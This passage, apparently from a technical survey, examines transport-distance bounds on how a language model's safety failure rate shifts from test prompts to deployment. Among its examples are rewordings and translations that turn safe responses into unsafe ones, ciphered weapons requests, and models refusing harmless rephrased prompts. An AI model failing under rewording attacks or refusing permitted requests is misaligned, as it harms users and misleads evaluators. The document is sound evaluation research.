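The same cap appears in robust statistics for a different reason. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method designed to keep a few corrupted data points from dominating a transport distance. The method can replace part of one distribution for a fixed penalty, which Mukherjee et al. prove is equivalent to ordinary transport with the cost capped at a level set by the penalty. Setting the cap at a distance of 1/L and multiplying the resulting transport distance by L gives the capped bound on the failure rate.

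Their proof includes a method for finding the outliers, which here are the novel prompts. A developer solves the capped problem, finds the pairs whose original distance exceeds the cap, and adds up their weight for each deployment prompt. In the worked example, this identifies the novel 5% of prompts, which the developer can then read.

*E-ROBOT* (La Vecchia and Liu, 2025) combines the cap with entropic regularisation. The only change to the calculation is to cap the entries of the distance table before running Sinkhorn's algorithm. For fixed ε and bounded support, the average sampling error of the paper's debiased distance falls like 1/√n in any dimension. The paper leaves open how to choose the cap and ε together. For a safety bound, L fixes the cap, so only ε remains to be chosen.

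If the table contains min(1, L × distance), ε is in units of failure probability, so with 1,000 prompts an ε of 0.01 can add 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Like S_ε, La Vecchia and Liu's debiased distance subtracts self-costs, so neither is suitable for a bound.

The cap makes the one-sided sampling margin smaller because a single prompt can now change the estimate by at most 1/n. With 10,000 prompts in each sample and 95% confidence, the margin on the failure-rate bound is 0.017, compared with 0.069 without the cap when L = 2 and distances go up to 2. If the 0.145 in the example came from samples of this size, adding the margin would raise it to 0.162.

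Sparse sampling can still make familiar prompts look novel. In the ten-dimensional box with 1,000 test prompts and no shift, a deployment prompt is on average about 0.43 from the nearest test prompt. With L = 3, the cap applies beyond a distance of 0.33, and about 96% of deployment prompts are farther than that from every test prompt. They would count as novel relative to the test list, although they come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

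### Leaving novel prompts unmatched

Ordinary transport has to match every deployment prompt with some test prompt. Unbalanced transport relaxes this requirement, and robust transport discards some of the prompts before matching the rest. Both can keep a few odd prompts from dominating the distance, but the resulting number bounds the failure rate only if the penalty for leaving prompts unmatched is large enough.

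Piccoli and Rossi (2013), in *On properties of the Generalized Wasserstein distance*, study a version with explicit penalties. Removing a unit of probability adds a to the total, and moving it adds b times the distance moved. *Generalized Wasserstein distance and its application to transport equations with source* (2012) explains the trade-off: moving probability carries the smaller penalty over short distances, removing it carries the smaller penalty over long ones, and the best solution can mix the two.

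Leaving a deployment prompt unmatched also leaves an equal weight of test prompts unmatched, so the total penalty is 2a per unit of weight. With a = ½ and b = L, this is exactly the capped cost, and the bound holds. If a is smaller, the bound may not hold. With a = 0.1, the novel 5% in the worked example would add 0.01 instead of 0.05, although all of those prompts might fail.

Researchers often deliberately set a low penalty for leaving weight unmatched. In an example from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026), 160 of 400 target points form a remote cluster of distractors. Balanced transport has to send full weight to remote points, while unbalanced transport sends less. This is useful if the cluster is contamination that an image generator should not learn to copy, but in a safety evaluation, a remote cluster of prompts may be a new kind of attack.

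*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021), a different paper from the one by Mukherjee and colleagues with the same main title, goes further and allows removal without penalty up to a set share. Its method deletes that share from each distribution, rescales what remains and computes the distance. In the worked example, with a share of 5%, it deletes the novel prompts and returns 0.05. Multiplying by L gives 0.10, but the model's failure rate could change by 0.145. If the other 95% had matched the test exactly, the distance would be zero, but the failure rate could still have risen by 5 percentage points.

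Unbalanced entropic transport usually replaces the fixed penalty with a smooth one. *Sample complexity of unbalanced entropic OT* (Andrade, Peyré and Poon, 2026) uses a formulation in which the plan's row and column totals may differ from P and Q, and a divergence penalises the difference. Relative entropy is a common choice, and it is finite here because it compares the row totals with P and the column totals with Q, but never P with Q.

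A simple case shows why this cost is also too low for a bound. Put all test prompts at one point and all deployment prompts at another, a distance r away, and leave out the entropy term that smooths the plan. Let ρ be the weight of the penalty on each side. The best plan matches a share exp(−r/(2ρ)) of the prompts, and its total cost is

2ρ × (1 − exp(−r/(2ρ))).

This cost is below r for every ρ, so L times the cost is below the possible change in failure rate whenever L × r is at most 1. With L = 2, r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the plan matches 37% of the prompts, and L times the cost gives a supposed limit of 0.63 on the change. But the model's failure rate could be 0 at one point and 1 at the other, a change of 1.

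One can still use the plan if one ignores its penalty and charges the unmatched prompts in full. Let u be the unmatched share. The leftover test prompts and leftover deployment prompts each have total weight u, and their failure rates can differ by at most 1. Hence

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L × (sum of π(x, y) × d(x, y)) + u.

The sum covers only the matched pairs, whose weights add up to 1 − u. In the worked example, the formula gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.145, the same as the capped cost. The formula requires that no row or column exceed its proper total. A smooth penalty does not guarantee this, so the developer may have to scale down some rows and columns first, which raises u.

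### Reporting novel prompts separately

Even a valid total doesn't show whether the distance comes from a few novel prompts or from a slight drift across all of them. A bound of 0.145 with L = 2 could come from the worked example, or from traffic in which every prompt is 0.0725 away from a test prompt. The developer needs to know which, because adding test prompts throughout would help if the whole distribution has drifted slightly, but if 5% of the traffic is novel, the developer should start by testing that 5%.

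A useful report would therefore give the novel share, examples of the novel prompts and the two contributions to the bound. In the worked example, these are up to 9.5 percentage points from matched prompts and up to 5 from novel ones. A natural threshold for "novel" is a distance of 1/L, beyond which no tested prompt limits the failure probability at all. Because L is uncertain, the developer should repeat the calculation for several values, as Khan and colleagues recommend. The same distances then give:

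| L | Threshold 1/L | From the 95% at 0.05 | From the 5% at 1.2 | Capped bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 1.000 |

Once the novel prompts are past the threshold, their contribution to the bound hardly depends on L. When L is large, the bound becomes vacuous because of the prompts close to the test set.

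Work on domain adaptation separates unfamiliar data in a similar way. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) reviews an error bound for target data that contains classes missing from the source. The bound has a separate term for the unknown classes, alongside the distance between source and target on the shared classes. Fang and colleagues split the deployment data by whether it falls inside the training support. They apply importance weights to the data inside and use labelled examples from outside to estimate the error there.

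For a safety evaluation, that means scoring responses to the novel prompts. If 10% of those responses fail, the novel prompts add about half a percentage point to R_Q, whereas the bound had to allow for five points.

The developer should also avoid treating all novel prompts as one group. Kaur's reporting template includes the distance from the test to each component of the deployment traffic, such as ordinary use and deliberate attacks. Suppose the novel 5% consists of 4% small talk in a new language and 1% ciphered requests for weapons. The small talk adds four times as much to the capped bound as the weapons requests do, because the bound counts prompts without weighting them by how much harm a failure would do.

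## Is a model's failure rate smooth enough for the bound to be useful?

The bound on the change in failure rate is L times a distance, so a developer who has measured the distance still needs a value for L. Test results can establish a minimum value for L, and recent measurements suggest that L is large for language models.

### A lower limit from two prompts

Rearranging the Lipschitz condition gives, for any two prompts,

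L ≥ |g(y) − g(x)| / d(x, y).

A single pair of prompts can rule out a small L. Suppose the model never fails on one prompt and always fails on a nearly identical one 0.1 away. Then L is at least 1/0.1 = 10. If P and Q are also 0.1 apart, L × W_1 is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

If a model always fails on one prompt and never fails on another, at any distance r from the first, the bound is vacuous once W_1 reaches r. The bound is therefore informative only if the test and deployment prompts are closer together, on average, than the closest pair of prompts with opposite outcomes.

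The developer has to estimate both failure probabilities from repeated responses. If x never fails in 20 responses and y fails in all 20, then with 90% confidence g(x) is at most 0.14 and g(y) is at least 0.86. If x and y are 0.1 apart, L is then at least 7.2. This reasoning requires choosing the pair in advance, so someone who searches thousands of pairs for the steepest one should confirm it with fresh responses. More data can only raise the lower limit on L.

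L also depends on how the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable one, so apart from small numerical differences, a prompt either always fails or never does. L is then 1 divided by the shortest distance between a failing prompt and a passing one. At higher temperatures the model samples its tokens, and g can take values between 0 and 1.

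### How much does wording matter?

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 0. They sent each request in its original wording and in four rewordings meant to preserve its meaning, such as a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Average rates of unsafe compliance hardly depended on the wording and stayed between 8% and 13%. Responses to individual requests were much less stable. For 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, the response was safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one other.

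Random variation does not explain these reversals. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, no verdict changed, even though almost all of one model's repeated responses differed in their text. Some rewordings softened the request, but excluding them made little difference. For 6% to 18% of harmless prompts, the models also answered the original wording but refused another.

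Compared with the original wording, a rewording changed a median of 26 out of 370 verdicts, or 7%. Many of these changes cancelled out in the average. The transport bound ignores this cancellation because it adds up the absolute change in every pair. A large L therefore means that the bound can't rule out a large change in the failure rate in deployment, though the actual change may be small.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure embedding distances, so their results don't give a value for L. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) measured embedding similarity in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*. They built about 10,000 harmless prompts in clusters of paraphrases and compared each refused prompt with its five nearest accepted ones. In their detailed analysis of one model, Mistral 7B, some refused prompts had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those neighbours. If the embeddings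 have length 1, a refused and an accepted prompt are then at most 0.45 apart. If failure means refusing a harmless request, L is at least 2.2. They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry", so some of the differences in outcome between similar prompts may be labelling errors.

L also depends on the judge, since g is the probability of a failing verdict. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored models with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation across models came from rewording alone. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), rewording the instructions of image-and-text classifiers typically changed the same input's unsafe score by 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement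 Instruments* (2026) found that changing the scorer moved unsafe rates more than changing the set of prompts, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. An L estimated with one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

### Choosing an embedding

L depends on the embedding, so a developer might look for one that makes it small. But the embedding affects the bound only through the relative distances between prompts. If every distance doubles, L halves and W_1 doubles, so L × W_1 stays the same.

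A coarse embedding that mostly records topic brings the two sets of prompts closer, but it can map prompts with different outcomes to the same point. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on teaching models to refuse more selectively, contains pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. If an embedding puts both prompts in a pair at the same point and their failure probabilities differ, no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

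Replacing g with its average over all prompts at the same point does not fix the bound. Suppose advocacy requests and requests for explanation share a point, and the model fails on 20% of the former and none of the latter. If advocacy makes up 10% of the test but 50% of the traffic, the failure rate rises from 2% to 10% while the distance stays at zero. The change in the mix of prompts appears as concept shift because the embedding is too coarse to separate the two kinds of request.

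A very fine embedding has the opposite problem. In the extreme case, any two different texts are 1 apart. L is then at most 1, but W_1 is also 1 unless some users repeat test prompts word for word.

The ideal embedding would place each prompt on a line at its failure probability. L would then be 1, and no other embedding could give a smaller L × W_1. Under any other embedding, the average of |g(Y) − g(X)| over the best coupling is at most L × W_1, and W_1 on the line cannot exceed that average. But placing deployment prompts on the line requires knowing how often the model fails on them, which is what the bound was meant to predict.

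### A representation with a linear final layer

Chen and Xia acknowledge that the Lipschitz constants of large networks such as Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are hard to analyse. They point out that researchers can instead measure the shift in a representation space, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. The model in their bound is then just the final layer, which is often linear.

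For a content filter, this gives a usable constant. Suppose the filter takes the dot product of the representation with a vector w and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. That function's slope is at most 1/4, so the filter's Lipschitz constant is at most a quarter of the length of w.

A language model also has a linear final layer, but that layer only scores possible next tokens. The model writes a response by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again, often hundreds of times. A judge then evaluates the response. Two prompts with the same final-layer representation can lead to different responses, because later steps also use the intermediate representations of every token in the prompt. The failure probability may therefore not be a function of the final-layer representation.

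Repetition also amplifies small differences. Suppose that switching from prompt x to prompt y changes the next-token probabilities by at most τ in total variation, whatever the model has written so far. One can then pair the two sampling processes so that they produce the same T tokens with probability at least (1 − τ)^T, and therefore

|g(y) − g(x)| ≤ 1 − (1 − τ)^T.

With τ = 0.01 and 256 tokens, the right side is 0.92, so a change of one percentage point per token could, in the worst case, move the failure probability from near 0 to near 1.

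The developer could instead train a linear classifier ĝ on the prompt's representation to predict failures. Its constant is easy to compute, but the bound then applies to the classifier's average prediction. To bound the failure rate, the developer has to add the average prediction errors, E_P|g − ĝ| and E_Q|g − ĝ|, and estimating the second requires scored responses from deployment.

### Lipschitz constants of attention

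One could also try to compute a Lipschitz constant from the model's weights. The main difficulty is the Transformer's attention operation, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed token vectors. The weights depend on products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, and they designed a variant that has one.

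In practice, normalisation layers keep the inputs bounded. For bounded inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the layer's weights and the size of its inputs. On real text in two older models, BERT and GPT-2, they found that the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), though they also constructed inputs for which it grew as √n. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore raises the theoretical limit tenfold and the constant on real text about threefold.

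This growth is modest, but it applies to only one attention layer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit for a whole network, but the product can be enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter model whose weights were kept small during training to guarantee such a limit. When the model matched an ordinary baseline's performance, the guaranteed limit was 10^264.

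The true constant may be far smaller than the theoretical limit. Castin and colleagues note that for simpler feed-forward networks, such limits appear to be much larger than the actual constants, which are hard to compute. But even the network's exact constant would not be the L in the bound, because it would describe how the network responds to changes in its own input vectors. L depends on distances measured with a separate embedding model, and it also covers the sampled response and the judge.

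### The arithmetic of rare failures

To certify a deployment failure rate of at most 0.1%, the developer needs L × W_1 to be at most 0.001, even if R_P is known to be zero. The table shows how close P and Q must be if the model's behaviour reverses completely between two prompts with the given similarity.

| Cosine similarity of the two prompts | Distance | L is at least | W_1 for a change of at most 5 points | W_1 for a change of at most 0.1 points |
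|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 0.995 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, even if 99.9% of the traffic repeated test prompts exactly, the other 0.1% could be only 0.1 away on average.

No realistic sample could confirm such a small distance. In the ten-dimensional box with no shift, each sample would need about 10^39 prompts for a typical deployment prompt to be within 0.0001 of a test prompt. With the capped cost, each sample would need about three million prompts to reduce the one-sided sampling margin to 0.001 at 95% confidence, and that margin does not include the distance itself.

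A low failure rate on the test does not imply a small L. If the model fails at most 0.2% of the time on each prompt, the failure rates of any two prompts differ by at most 0.002, so L may well be small. If the model always fails on a few prompts and never fails on the rest, R_P can be the same while L is very large. A test that samples one response per prompt can't distinguish these cases.

### Using a typical sensitivity

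L is a worst case over all pairs of prompts, and the failure rate may change much less steeply between most pairs. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) call the global constant computationally intractable in *TRACE*, a method for analysing how replacing a model changes its error. They measure how steeply the loss changes with the input at each held-out example and use a high quantile of these values, such as the 99th percentile, in place of L. Their guarantee applies only if this quantile is at least as large as the true constant, which is not assured because the steepest 1% of examples may lie far above it.

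The percentile is also uncertain. With 1,000 held-out examples, the inequality Anjidani and colleagues use guarantees it only to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the reported 99th percentile could be the 95th.

Text prompts change in discrete steps, so the developer can't compute a slope at a single prompt and would have to compare pairs of prompts instead. In the median figure from Zhou and colleagues, a rewording changed 7% of the verdicts. If each rewording is 0.2 from the original, the slope is 5 where the verdict changed and 0 where it didn't. The 90th percentile of the slopes is then 0 and the 99th is 5, so the estimate of L depends almost entirely on the choice of percentile.

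Local sensitivity gives a valid bound if each test prompt x has its own constant L(x), large enough for every deployment prompt paired with it:

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ average of L(X) × d(X, Y).

Suppose the local Lipschitz constant L(x) is 0.5 for 90% of the test prompts and 10 for the rest, and every prompt moves by 0.02. Averaging L(x) over the prompts gives a bound of 0.029, compared with 0.20 for the global constant of 10. However, L(x) must also hold for deployment prompts that nobody has scored.

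### Allowing exceptions

The probabilistic Lipschitz condition used by Courty and colleagues allows a share φ of the pairs to violate the Lipschitz inequality and adds φ to the bound. In the example where 7% of verdicts change, setting φ = 0.07 covers every reversal, and L can be zero for the other pairs. The resulting bound of 7 percentage points might be acceptable for common, mild failures, but it is too loose to certify a failure rate of 0.1%.

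Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, use a margin instead of φ. Their system detects machine-written text by comparing a score with a threshold, so its verdict jumps at the threshold even though the score changes smoothly. To apply the idea to failures, suppose a prompt fails exactly when a score s(x) exceeds c, and let L_s be the Lipschitz constant of s. Leaving out sampling error, for any margin m > 0,

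R_Q ≤ R_P + (share of test prompts with c − m ≤ s(x) ≤ c) + L_s × W_1 / m.

If a deployment prompt fails while its paired test prompt passes, either the test prompt's score was within m of the threshold, which the middle term counts, or the two scores differ by more than m. The average difference is at most L_s × W_1, so by Markov's inequality the scores differ by more than m in at most a share L_s × W_1 / m of the pairs. With L_s = 1, W_1 = 0.01, m = 0.2 and 3% of test prompts within m of the threshold, the failure rate can rise by at most 3 + 5 = 8 percentage points.

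Unlike φ, this limit requires no deployment labels, but it shrinks slowly as W_1 falls. If the share of test prompts within m of the threshold is about m, the best margin gives a limit of 2√(L_s × W_1). With L_s = 1, a limit of 0.1 percentage points then requires a W_1 of 0.00000025, which is even smaller than the ordinary bound requires. The method also needs a smooth score that determines failure. Liang and Li's score is smooth because it is linear in the text's representation. A judge may rate a language model's responses on a scale, but that rating can jump between similar prompts just as a verdict can.

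### Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimisation

Another approach drops L and computes the highest failure rate among all distributions within a certain distance of P. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed it to choose decisions or train models that hold up under the worst such distribution. In a safety evaluation the model is fixed, so only the worst case itself matters:

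V = maximum of R_Q′ over all distributions Q′ with D(P, Q′) ≤ ρ.

Here ρ is the radius of a ball around P. The distance D resembles OT_ε, but its entropy term compares the coupling with P and a reference distribution ν, which the developer chooses in advance. If the deployment distribution lies in the ball, then R_Q ≤ V, no matter how steep g is.

Wang and colleagues prove that V equals

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + λε × E_P[ log E_ν[ exp((g(Z) − λ d(X, Z)) / (λε)) ] ],

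where X is a test prompt, Z is an alternative prompt drawn from ν, and the value at λ = 0 is defined as a limit. For a fixed λ, each test prompt may spread its weight over alternatives. The spread gains g(Z) in failures but loses λ per unit of distance and λε per unit of relative entropy. The best spread weights each alternative by the exponential in the formula, and the logarithm, multiplied by λε, is the resulting net gain. Minimising over λ enforces the radius.

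As ε goes to 0, and if ν covers the whole space, the expression to minimise becomes

λρ + E_P[maximum over z of g(z) − λ d(X, z)].

If g has Lipschitz constant L, setting λ = L makes each maximum equal to g(X), so the expression becomes R_P + Lρ. This is the familiar bound with ρ in place of W_1, so minimising over λ gives a bound at least as tight.

The improvement can be large when the failure rate rises steeply but far from the test prompts. Suppose all test prompts sit at one point where the model never fails, and it always fails in a small region 0.5 away. If the failure rate g climbs from 0 to 1 over the last 0.01 before that region, L is 100. With ρ = 0.01, the Lipschitz bound is 1, but the worst case is 0.02, because at most 2% of the prompts can move a distance of 0.5 within that radius.

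#### What it would take on text

Wang and colleagues tested the method on inventory planning, investment portfolios and adversarial classification, none of which involves generated text. For a fixed model, minimising over the single number λ is easy, but the inputs are much harder to obtain.

The developer first needs a reference distribution ν that covers everything users might send. Expanding the entropy term shows that D(P, Q) equals OT_ε(P, Q) plus ε times the relative entropy of Q with respect to ν. The radius has to cover both terms, so OT_ε alone is too small unless ν equals Q. If users send anything outside the support of ν, the required radius is infinite, so support mismatch, which ordinary transport tolerates, is a problem again.

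The formula also uses g(Z) for prompts that were not in the test, so the developer would have to draw a large pool of prompts from ν, generate several responses to each and have the judge score them. The same pool can serve every test prompt, since only the distances differ. But a finite pool makes the estimate too low on average, because the logarithm of a sample average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. For example, if 0.1% of a test prompt's close alternatives fail and the pool contains 100 of those alternatives, the pool has a 90% chance of including no failure among them.

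Rare failures remain difficult to bound even with perfect knowledge of g. Suppose the alternatives to each test prompt are weighted by exp(−distance/ε), and 0.1% of this weighted neighbourhood always fails while the rest never does. Spreading each test prompt over its neighbourhood uses up part of the radius. If none of the radius is left, V is 0.1%, but if 0.01 is left and ε = 0.1, V is 3.7%. For V to stay below 0.2% at the same ε, at most 0.00004 can be left.

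The distribution that attains the worst case may be more useful than V. In an ordinary Wasserstein ball around n test prompts, this distribution can be supported on at most n + 1 points, while the Sinkhorn version spreads over the whole support of ν. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives algorithms for sampling from the Sinkhorn version and suggests using the samples as stress-test scenarios. For a language model, the samples would tend to be prompts that are close to the test set and make the model fail, and a developer could learn from reading them even if the radius was wrong.

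## Do measured distances track measured changes in error?

A distance can correlate with changes in error, so that larger distances tend to come with larger changes. It can also bound them, so that no change exceeds a constant L times the distance. Neither property implies the other. Suppose four deployments lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the test set, and a developer believes L = 0.5. The failure rate should then change by at most 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points. If the actual changes are 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, distance and change correlate perfectly, but every change exceeds the bound. If they are 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the bound holds every time, although the failure rate changes least in the farthest deployment.

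The experiments closest to this question mostly report scatter plots or correlations, and many of them use image classifiers rather than language models.

### A bound that uses the target labels

Chen and Xia's bound adds a concept-shift term to the transport term. They tested it on data from a contest to predict enzyme transition temperatures, which covers about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate deployment. The estimated bounds are generally slightly higher than the test error, so they are both valid and close.

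Most of this agreement comes from a concept-shift term rather than the distance between inputs. Chen and Xia compute this term from the labels of the new family, and they attribute the contest's prediction failures to its large size. A bound that includes it can follow the error perfectly even if the distance plays no part. Suppose a model predicts 50 °C for every enzyme, which is correct for all the training families. Three new families have temperatures of 55, 60 and 70 °C, so the model's errors and the concept-shift terms are both 5, 10 and 20 degrees. The transport term is zero because the model's output never changes. All three points lie exactly on the diagonal, wherever the new enzymes are in the input space.

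The 60 training families were those with the smallest error in pretraining, so the harder families all became targets. This choice probably widened the range of errors, which makes a trend easier to see.

Chen and Xia also used two image tasks. ColoredMNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits whose colours shift between training and test, and PACS has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles. They measured distances between the networks' internal representations and saved each network 50 times during training. The bound followed the test error well on ColoredMNIST. It was much looser on PACS, though it still rose and fell with the error within each run.

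In these plots, the network changes from point to point while the data stay the same, whereas a developer has a fixed model and new prompts. The 50 points from one run also come from successive versions of one network, so they provide much less evidence than 50 separate deployments would.

In a synthetic experiment from the same paper that is closer to the developer's problem, Chen and Xia trained a logistic regression on ten-dimensional inputs and then shifted the inputs by increasing amounts. The test error barely changed, because the model had learned a rule that also held for the shifted inputs. The transport term grows with each shift, so a developer who used it as a forecast would have wrongly expected the error to rise.

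### Replacing a model

TRACE, the method of Anjidani and colleagues, instead bounds how much the error on the original data changes when a developer replaces a model with one trained on new data. The evaluation data stay fixed while the model changes. The bound is the sum of the two models' generalisation gaps, the average difference between their outputs, and a transport term. The transport term is a distance between image features multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to its input.

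In the main test, a deployment gate, Anjidani and colleagues took a classifier trained on photographs and fine-tuned 20 candidate replacements on sketches. They scored each candidate by adding the output difference to the transport term, then measured how much its risk on photographs had risen. The rank correlation between the score and the rise in risk was 0.944. They counted candidates as harmful if their risk rose by more than 0.13, and the score separated these perfectly from the rest (AUROC 1.000).

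These figures are not evidence for the transport term. Anjidani and colleagues report in an appendix that the distance was nearly constant across the 20 candidates, so the score effectively reduced to the output difference. A simple baseline based on the classifier's confidence did almost as well at the same threshold, with an AUROC of 0.980, and tied with the score at the other two thresholds they tried.

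Distances did vary in another of their experiments. They trained a classifier on photographs and adapted it to paintings, adding 50 labelled paintings per round. One strategy chose the paintings that minimised a transport distance to the photographs, and the other chose those that minimised maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance. The table gives the distance and the absolute change in error on photographs, in percentage points.

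| Labelled paintings | Transport distance | Change in error | MMD | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0182 | 5.8 | 0.177 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.0051 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 0.0043 | 6.8 | 0.106 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.0036 | 5.7 | 0.099 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 0.0034 | 5.1 | 0.098 | 4.5 |

The rank correlation between distance and change in error is 0.7 for the transport strategy and −0.7 for the MMD strategy. Each strategy has only five rounds, so either correlation could be due to chance. The largest fall in transport distance, from 0.0182 to 0.0051, came with the largest rise in error.

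On synthetic data the correlations were much higher, at 0.98 for a task with two round clusters and 0.82 for one with two crescents. But the severity of the shift was one of the settings these tests varied, and any quantity that grows with severity will correlate with the increase in error in them, even if it cannot compare two different kinds of shift. In one of the cluster runs, the transport term contributed 0.005 to a total bound of 32.7, and nearly all the rest came from the output difference.

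#### Is the estimated bound guaranteed?

It is not, because the gradient quantile that stands in for the Lipschitz constant may be too low.

A separate problem is that the theorem uses W_1, but the software computes a Sinkhorn divergence with squared distance as the cost. If every feature vector moves by 0.1 in the same direction, W_1 is 0.1 and this divergence is 0.01, for any ε. The 0.0182 in the table would correspond to a uniform shift of about 0.13, seven times as large. Squaring shrinks distances below 1, so the transport term can be far too low.

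In practice, the other terms made the total large enough. In the seven synthetic runs that Anjidani and colleagues list, the estimated bound was 34 to 131 times the actual change. They also give ratios of 6 to 30 for the experiment with paintings, but those divide a rescaled ranking score by percentage points of error, so they do not test whether the bound held.

### Transport between outputs and labels

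Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) uses transport to estimate a classifier's error directly, without a Lipschitz constant. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) compare the class probabilities that the classifier outputs on new data with the true labels of the old data. Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The distance between an output and a label is the largest difference in any entry, and the estimated error is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing outputs with labels.

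Suppose a classifier with two classes outputs 0.9 for class A and 0.1 for class B on every new input. Averaging confidence, the older method, would estimate an error of 10%. If the old data contain equal numbers of A and B, COT has to pair half of the outputs with B, at a distance of 0.9, and the other half with A, at a distance of 0.1. These distances average to an estimated error of 50%, which is correct if the new data are also evenly divided.

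That condition is essential because the method assumes that each class is as common in the new data as in the old. Lu and colleagues tested COT on images and text under 17 combinations of data set and type of shift. It was more accurate than average confidence in all 17, with mean errors between 1.2 and 17.8 percentage points. COT's largest error came from images of object subtypes missing from the training data. On those images, average confidence was off by 31.4 points, and a variant of COT with a learned threshold was off by 10.5.

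COT estimates the error but does not give an upper bound on it. If a classifier confidently swaps two equally common classes, its outputs match the expected mix of labels exactly, so COT estimates an error of zero when the true error is 100%. Lu and colleagues found that COT severely underestimates error much less often than earlier methods do, but their theory does not rule out such underestimates.

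A later paper, *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025), uses COT as a baseline for a method that estimates accuracy from a classifier's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. The method was more accurate than COT on most data sets, but COT did better on two collections of artificially corrupted photographs. On one of them, CIFAR-100C, the mean error was 2.4 points for COT and 6.6 for the main version of ALSA.

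Liu and colleagues also show that estimates can correlate highly with true accuracy and still be inaccurate. They tested how well each method predicted the accuracy of a network that classifies research papers from later years. COT's estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true accuracies but were off by 6.6 points on average. Their R², which measures how close the estimates are to the true values, was −1.12. A negative R² means that always guessing the average true accuracy would have been better.

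*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies a transport estimator to radar and, like COT, uses the training labels as its reference. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate, and they did not get worse as the detector's predicted labels drifted from the true ones. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that methods that use only the model's own outputs become less reliable under shift, and it adds a general-purpose model as a second source of evidence.

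*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that estimating error this way still requires an assumption about how training and test labels are related. COT's assumption is especially awkward for a safety evaluation. If a developer trained a classifier to predict which responses fail, COT would assume that failures are as common in deployment as in the test, which is what the developer wants to find out.

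### Shifts in real user prompts

The largest study of language models is Seegmiller and Preum's *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first message of each English conversation and divided the messages by date, region and type of user, which depended on how early someone had joined and how many prompts they sent per day. This produced 192 shifts, each from one set of training prompts to a different set of evaluation prompts.

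Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the evaluation group. Both models answered 100 prompts from that group, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

Their main distance measure is MAUVE, which other researchers developed to compare machine-written text with human text. It converts every prompt to an embedding, clusters the embeddings and calculates the share of each prompt set in each cluster. It then uses relative entropy to compare both lists of shares with mixtures of the two, and summarises the comparisons as one number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the sets are more alike. Another measure, the Δ-score, is the probability that a random new prompt is more typical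 of the training prompts than a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 when nothing has shifted and lower when the new prompts are less typical.

| Shift between | Number of shifts | MAUVE | Δ-score | Oracle wins | Oracle loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples (baseline) | 72 | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – |
| User groups | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% |
| Time periods | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% |
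| Regions | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% |

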